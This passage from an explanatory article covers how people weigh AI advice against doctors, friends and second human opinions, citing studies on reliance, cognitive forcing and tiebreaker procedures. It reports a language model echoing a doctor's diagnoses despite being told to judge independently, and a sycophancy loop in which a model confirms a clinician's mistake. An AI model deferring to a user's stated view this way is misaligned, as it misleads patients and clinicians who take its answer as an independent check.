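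| Case | AI right | Doctor right | When they disagree: AI right | When they disagree: doctor right | When they disagree: neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard simulated cases | 83% | 36% | 76% | 9% | 16% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| Brief description against an examination | 40% | 70% | 17% | 58% | 25% |

Whether the last row is closer to a patient's situation depends on how much information the chatbot has. In a simulated case, the system can get a finding on request because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the result. A chatbot at home cannot feel a swollen abdomen or listen to a chest. The patient also decides what to mention, and may leave out a medicine because she does not know it matters. But the chatbot may get more information than a clinician about embarrassing symptoms, which people may find easier to describe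 to a machine.

Among the Shanghai doctors, 81% also chose failure to fit the individual patient as a main risk of AI health advice. Advice that is generally right can be wrong for a particular patient because of their age, other illnesses or medication.

Simulated cases also end with a diagnosis, whereas a doctor can ask a patient to come back in a week and reconsider if the patient is no better. A doctor who gets fewer diagnoses right at the first visit may still catch many mistakes in time. Very hard published cases are a poor sample of ordinary illness. A system's high score on rare diseases doesn't show whether it can recognise when a tension headache needs no intervention.

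### What a patient can do when they differ

A patient can decide what to do without first deciding who is right. Suppose her doctor thinks her chest pain is acid reflux, a chatbot lists a heart problem as a possibility, and she puts the chance of a heart problem at only 10%. If missing a heart problem would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, going is the better choice whenever that chance is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. At 10%, she should go, even though she thinks the doctor is probably right. The threshold is higher when the extra care has its own risks, as when a scan leads to a biopsy of a harmless nodule.

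When the problem is less urgent, a patient has time to find out why the answers differ. She can ask the doctor which finding rules out the chatbot's suggestion, then give that finding to the chatbot. If the chatbot did not already have it, the disagreement may disappear.

It helps to keep the two opinions independent at first. In Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT*, the physician Adam Rodman advises patients to give a chatbot as much context and objective data as possible, ask what else the problem could be, and perhaps leave out the doctor's assessment so that it doesn't influence the answer. Xu's team found that doctors deferred more to an AI answer they had seen first, so a patient could describe her symptoms and hear the doctor's view before mentioning what the chatbot said. If she never mentioned it, the doctor would have no chance to explain a difference.

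If the disagreement remains, someone else may have to resolve it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe three proposals for clinicians who disagree with an AI: defer to it, overrule it, or ask a second human. A patient facing surgery or another step she can't reverse has the most reason to ask a second doctor, if waiting is safe. That doctor can examine her and may find information that the first doctor and the chatbot didn't have. A second chatbot given the same description can't examine her and may well repeat the first one's mistake.

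## Design choices that keep human correction influential

A patient can stop her doctor's opinion and her chatbot's from influencing each other only if she remembers to keep them apart. People who build assistants, run clinics or plan lessons can arrange this separation for their users, patients or students. Their aim should be for human corrections to change minds more often when the human is right than when the human is wrong, not simply to give human objections more weight. This requires people to tell right AI advice from wrong and act on the difference, a skill that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls *appropriate reliance*.

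Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, while a friend gets 700 right, with independent errors. The friend objects to 380 of the AI's answers, rightly in 140 cases and wrongly in 240. A listener who ignores every objection gets 800 right. If a new design leads her to accept half of all objections, she gains 70 right answers and loses 120, which leaves her with 750 and replaces over-reliance on the AI with under-reliance. If she instead accepts 100 of the right objections and 40 of the wrong ones, she gets 860. She does better than ignoring her friend only if she accepts right objections at more than 1.7 times the rate at which she accepts wrong ones (240/140).

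A design can help people respond correctly to an AI's advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice. People responded correctly 61.8% of the time when they saw only an overall recommendation, and 66.9% of the time when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each kind of data the AI had used. The improvement came from following the AI more often rather than from judging its advice better. Across the experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those.

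### Committing to an answer first

A human correction is at a disadvantage because it comes after the AI's answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who looked up information with a chatbot mostly checked its answers by seeing whether other sources agreed. They had read the chatbot's answer first, so they compared the other sources with it, even if they had little trust in chatbots. Visiting more websites did not predict more accurate answers. Someone who writes down her own answer, or a friend's, before seeing the chatbot's has something else to compare it with.

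Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others used one of three *cognitive forcing* designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of an answer. Depending on the design, they had to commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

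| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so people must have benefited less from the AI's correct answers. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that these designs made people rely less on correct predictions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's works better than the other two.

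Newer tests have found the same trade-off, or no benefit. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying an AI's advice and showing it selectively could reduce over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy demanding thinking.

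Having people commit to an answer before they see advice may protect the answers they feel sure of, whether or not those answers are right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found in a small analysis that people who were surer of their first answer switched to the AI's less often, even after accounting for whether each answer was right. Confidence in a first answer may also make people resist a friend's correction.

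Thinking first also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use a language model while working on an essay. With enough time, people who got the model late did best among the groups that had it, apparently because they had formed their own view of the material and could use the model to check it. Under time pressure, late access helped little, and people who had the model from the start wrote the best essays.

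*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which doctors gained no clear benefit from answering before they saw an AI's opinion. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, though the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors did with it, so seeing its opinion early carried little risk. With a weaker AI, answering first might have been an advantage.

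The trial also suggested that typing a first answer into the chat can influence the AI's answer. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in a sample of 29 cases where it had received those answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where it had received no answers, its list included all three diagnoses given by a doctor in the other group just 3% of the time. A doctor who shares her answer first may therefore get much of it back as an apparently independent opinion. An assistant could avoid this by recording the user's answer but withholding it from the model until the model has given its own.

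*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's dislike of doctors using AI for diagnosis disappeared when the doctor looked at the AI's output only after forming a judgement. People saw this order as a safeguard against relying too much on the AI. However, their willingness to follow the medical advice changed less than their trust did.

### A second opinion, always or on request

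An assistant or workplace system could also show a person's opinion next to the AI's, in the hope that a disagreement will prompt the user to examine both answers. In the first experiment by Lu and colleagues, with 428 people, showing both opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance.

Participants judged 20 film reviews, and the AI judged 15 of them correctly. The second opinions came from workers in a pilot study, whom Lu and colleagues had selected by how often they agreed with the AI. Each review had only two possible answers, so readers can calculate how often those workers were right from the published agreement rates.

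| Peers' agreement with the AI | Peers right overall | Peers right when they disagreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance (standard deviations) | Rise in under-reliance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 52% | 27% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 26% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

In every group, most of the peers' objections were wrong. The peers who disagreed most often had the largest effect on participants, even though they were less accurate than a coin toss. Few people would choose such an adviser, so this tests second opinions under unfavorable conditions. The result is still a reason for caution in any system that shows a randomly chosen colleague's view.

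Participants reacted about equally to correct and incorrect objections. Compared with seeing no second opinion, an objection from one of the more agreeable peers cut the odds of following the AI by about 70% when the AI was right and 68% when it was wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a rough sign of the AI's overall quality, without working out who was right about each review. Similarly, a lone dissenter in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of five AIs made people less likely to follow correct majorities without clearly helping them resist wrong ones.

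Whether this kind of caution improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Opinions from the most agreeable peers lowered over-reliance by 12 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, people would gain about 3 right answers per 100 questions and lose between 4 and 5. If the two effects stayed the same size, the second opinions would improve accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 66% of the time. In the second experiment, with 516 people, accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that saw second opinions than in the group that saw none.

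The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom had to click a button to see a peer's opinion. Lu and colleagues hoped that people would ask mainly when the AI was wrong, but the tendency to do so was weak. Among those who asked at least once for the opinion of a peer from the agreeable group, the average chance of asking was 51% when the AI was wrong and 47% when it was right.

Requesting peers' opinions helped under narrow conditions. Lu and colleagues compared 31 people who had requested opinions from agreeable peers with similar people who had no such option. Over-reliance on the AI was 47% among those who asked and 61% among the others, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73% among those who asked and 69% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 44 people who had requested opinions from the least agreeable peers, over-reliance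 fell but under-reliance rose.

Lu and colleagues attribute the better result to the peers' agreement with the AI, which limited their false alarms. The calculated accuracies suggest a simpler reason, that these peers were much better at the task. The comparison was also exploratory. It matched people on characteristics such as age and education, but people who choose to ask for another opinion may differ in other ways, such as being more careful.

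Another drawback of a request button is that almost two thirds of the people who had one never used it. When Lu and colleagues counted everyone who had the option, under-reliance rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly. Someone who feels sure of the AI's answer has no reason to ask for a second opinion, even if she most needs one, though a friend could still reach her by volunteering it. Lu and colleagues propose showing second opinions when the AI's confidence is low and adding the peer's reasons, so that people have something to evaluate besides the disagreement.

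### Sending disagreements to a second human

When people react to every objection in the same way, it may be better to let someone else settle the disagreement. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues study a procedure in which a human and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human, who also judges independently, breaks the tie. At least one human therefore supports every final decision.

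The table shows the procedure applied to 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI is right in 800 and the first human in 700, and their errors are independent. The second human is also right 70% of the time.

| | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI and first human both right | 560 | 560 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 168 |
| Only the first human right | 140 | 98 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 |
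| Total | 1,000 | 826 |

The AI and the first human disagree in 380 cases, and the second human settles 266 of those correctly. This brings the total to 826 correct answers, 26 more than the AI would get alone and 42 more than a majority vote of three such humans would get. The procedure takes 1,380 human judgements, whereas the majority vote would take about 2,420 if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed. However, an organisation willing to let the AI decide alone would pay for all 1,380 judgements to gain 26 correct answers.

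The gain depends heavily on the second human making different mistakes from the first. Suppose she gives the same answer as the first human in a quarter of cases, right or wrong, because they learned from the same teacher. She judges the rest independently, so she is still right 70% of the time overall. She then backs the AI in only 126 of the 240 cases where it alone is right, and backs the first human in about 108 of the 140 where he alone is right. The total number of correct answers falls to about 795, which is worse than the AI alone. The procedure loses its advantage over the AI once the two humans share answers in this way in more than about 21% of cases.

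Errors that the AI shares with the first human also lower accuracy, because the second human never sees those cases. If both were wrong in 150 cases instead of 60, and their individual accuracies stayed the same, they would disagree in only 200. A second human who was right in 70% of those would bring the total of correct answers to 790. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about screening photographs of the back of the eye, where a tiebreaker can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers do not share them.

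In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest after prison. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45. It also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could recognise only 51% of the time, so as tiebreakers they were mostly guessing and could add little.

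Berger and colleagues explain the advantage by looking at cases where the first human and the AI disagreed. The table shows how often each method reached the right answer in those cases.

| When the human and AI disagree | Share of all cases | Human advised by the AI | Second human breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. A second human acting as tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often. Per 100 cases, people who received advice settled about 17 or 18 disagreements correctly, while tiebreakers settled about 21 correctly.

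The tiebreaker results are mixed for anyone who wants correct human objections to count. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong and the first human was right. People tended to find the same cases hard as the AI did, even without seeing its answer. People who received advice sided with the AI in 34% and 20% of these disagreements, respectively, so tiebreakers were only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On these averages, always siding with the AI would have settled about as many disagreements correctly as using a tiebreaker. Tiebreakers were more useful in individual datasets where the AI was no better than the humans.

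Choosing a better tiebreaker improves results. When Berger and colleagues assigned a high-performing tiebreaker to people who did poorly on their own, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 percentage points. With a low-performing tiebreaker, it did slightly worse than AI advice. Disagreements arose in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a clinic could reserve its senior doctors for the cases where there is disagreement.

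These results come from simulations that combine judgements people had already made. A real tiebreaker may know that she is seeing the case because two others disagreed, and may guess which answer came from the AI. Breast screening, where two readers often examine each scan, gives some idea of real practice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, human second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a human. Even so, final accuracy was lower with an AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. The paper also describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The trial found about as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but 38% more cases needed someone to resolve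 a disagreement.

The woman with the rug can try a small version of this herself by asking a second friend whether a wool rug is safe in a cold wash, without mentioning that anyone has already answered. The second friend's answer will be most useful if she did not learn about laundry from the first.

### How an assistant replies to a reported disagreement

Often there is no second human to ask, and the woman may tell her assistant that her friend thinks the rug will shrink. The assistant could accept the friend's answer, keep its own, or set out the evidence for each. If it always accepts the friend's answer or always keeps its own, she learns nothing from its reply about who is right, because the reply would have been the same either way.

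To be useful, the assistant's reply should depend on whether the friend is right. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 questions, the assistant concedes 70% of the disagreements in which the friend is right and 20% of those in which she is wrong. These rates are invented. A listener who always accepts the assistant's final answer would get 850 right, compared with 800 if the assistant always held firm and 700 if it always gave way.

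To reply in this way, the assistant needs to know why the friend disagrees. Her disagreement alone is weak evidence, but it is much stronger if she ruined a similar rug in the same machine. An assistant could ask for her reasons before deciding whether to concede. Developers can also adjust how readily a model concedes. The chatbot-building tool in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* has an "assertiveness" slider, which runs from deferring to the user to keeping an answer unless the user produces a source that contradicts it. The highest setting might be too strict, since a friend can rarely cite a source for her own experience with a rug. The study did not measure how the slider affected what users believed.

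In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses overlapped with the doctors', which suggests that a human opinion can shape a model's answer before the model has considered the evidence. Some of that overlap may have been harmless, because a doctor's diagnosis can be a good suggestion, but this influence becomes dangerous when the doctor is wrong. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which a clinician's mistaken diagnosis steers the model, and the model's confident reply then seems to confirm the mistake. The paper suggests, as ideas to test, asking about the case in neutral terms first, recording both judgements before sharing either, and telling the model to challenge the assumptions in the question.

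Everett and colleagues tested a reply that sets out both sides. After the doctor and the AI had each assessed a case, the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both. Among doctors who had answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors using an ordinary version of the model had not improved significantly. The summary may explain some of this difference, but doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI (only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial). The summary's separate effect is unknown because the trial did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without one, although those who saw the AI's opinion first could choose whether to see it.

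The disagreement in that trial was between the AI and its user. A patient who reports what her doctor said is in a weaker position, because she may not remember the doctor's reasons or be able to defend them. A summary would then contain the AI's full argument but only a fragment of the doctor's. The AI is also both a party to the dispute and the author of the summary, and readers may find its side more convincing simply because it is better written. An assistant could reduce this problem by saying what the doctor might have seen or felt during an examination, and by giving the patient a specific question to take back to the doctor. In the trial, the AI also left out the summary in 10% of the cases in which the doctor had answered first.

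### Teaching children to find AI errors

Children who know that chatbots make mistakes may be more willing to listen when a parent points one out. In the assertiveness slider study, 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built and tested their own chatbots in workshops lasting two days to six weeks. When a learner's instructions were vague or inconsistent, the researchers' system secretly rewrote some replies so that they still read well but were wrong. Learners could ask a second model to check a reply, or compare two models' answers to the same question. They also saw a bar showing how confident the model was, separate from how sure the chatbot sounded.

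In surveys, the middle and high school pupils reported greater awareness of AI errors after the workshops than before. But they were rating their own understanding, and *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* did not compare them with pupils who had no such lessons. A better test would give children a mixture of right and wrong answers and count both the errors they catch and the right answers they reject. If it counted only the errors caught, a child who had learned to call every answer wrong would get a perfect score, even though she would be no better at judging whether her mother's correction was right.

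The hidden errors may also have misled some pupils into thinking that a carefully instructed chatbot doesn't make mistakes, because the errors stopped once a pupil wrote clear instructions. Lessons could avoid this by including some errors that remain however well a pupil words the question.

In the word-guessing game by Flanagan and colleagues, most children stopped following their robot partner after it made two mistakes, but they did not always blame the robot. When the researchers asked why it had started giving wrong answers, some children said the game had got harder, or that they had pressed the wrong button. A parent or teacher who corrects a device could therefore say plainly that the device was wrong, and show how she knows.

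Designers might want a device to apologise for its mistakes, since the six- and seven-year-olds trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic person. But the robot in this game gave four wrong answers in a row, apologising after each one, so children who kept trusting it lost more points. Flanagan and colleagues see apologies as a way to keep children from giving up on a technology that makes occasional errors, which would help when the device is usually right. An apology could better support a human correction if the device also gave the right answer and credited the person who spotted the mistake, so that the child learned whom to believe next time.
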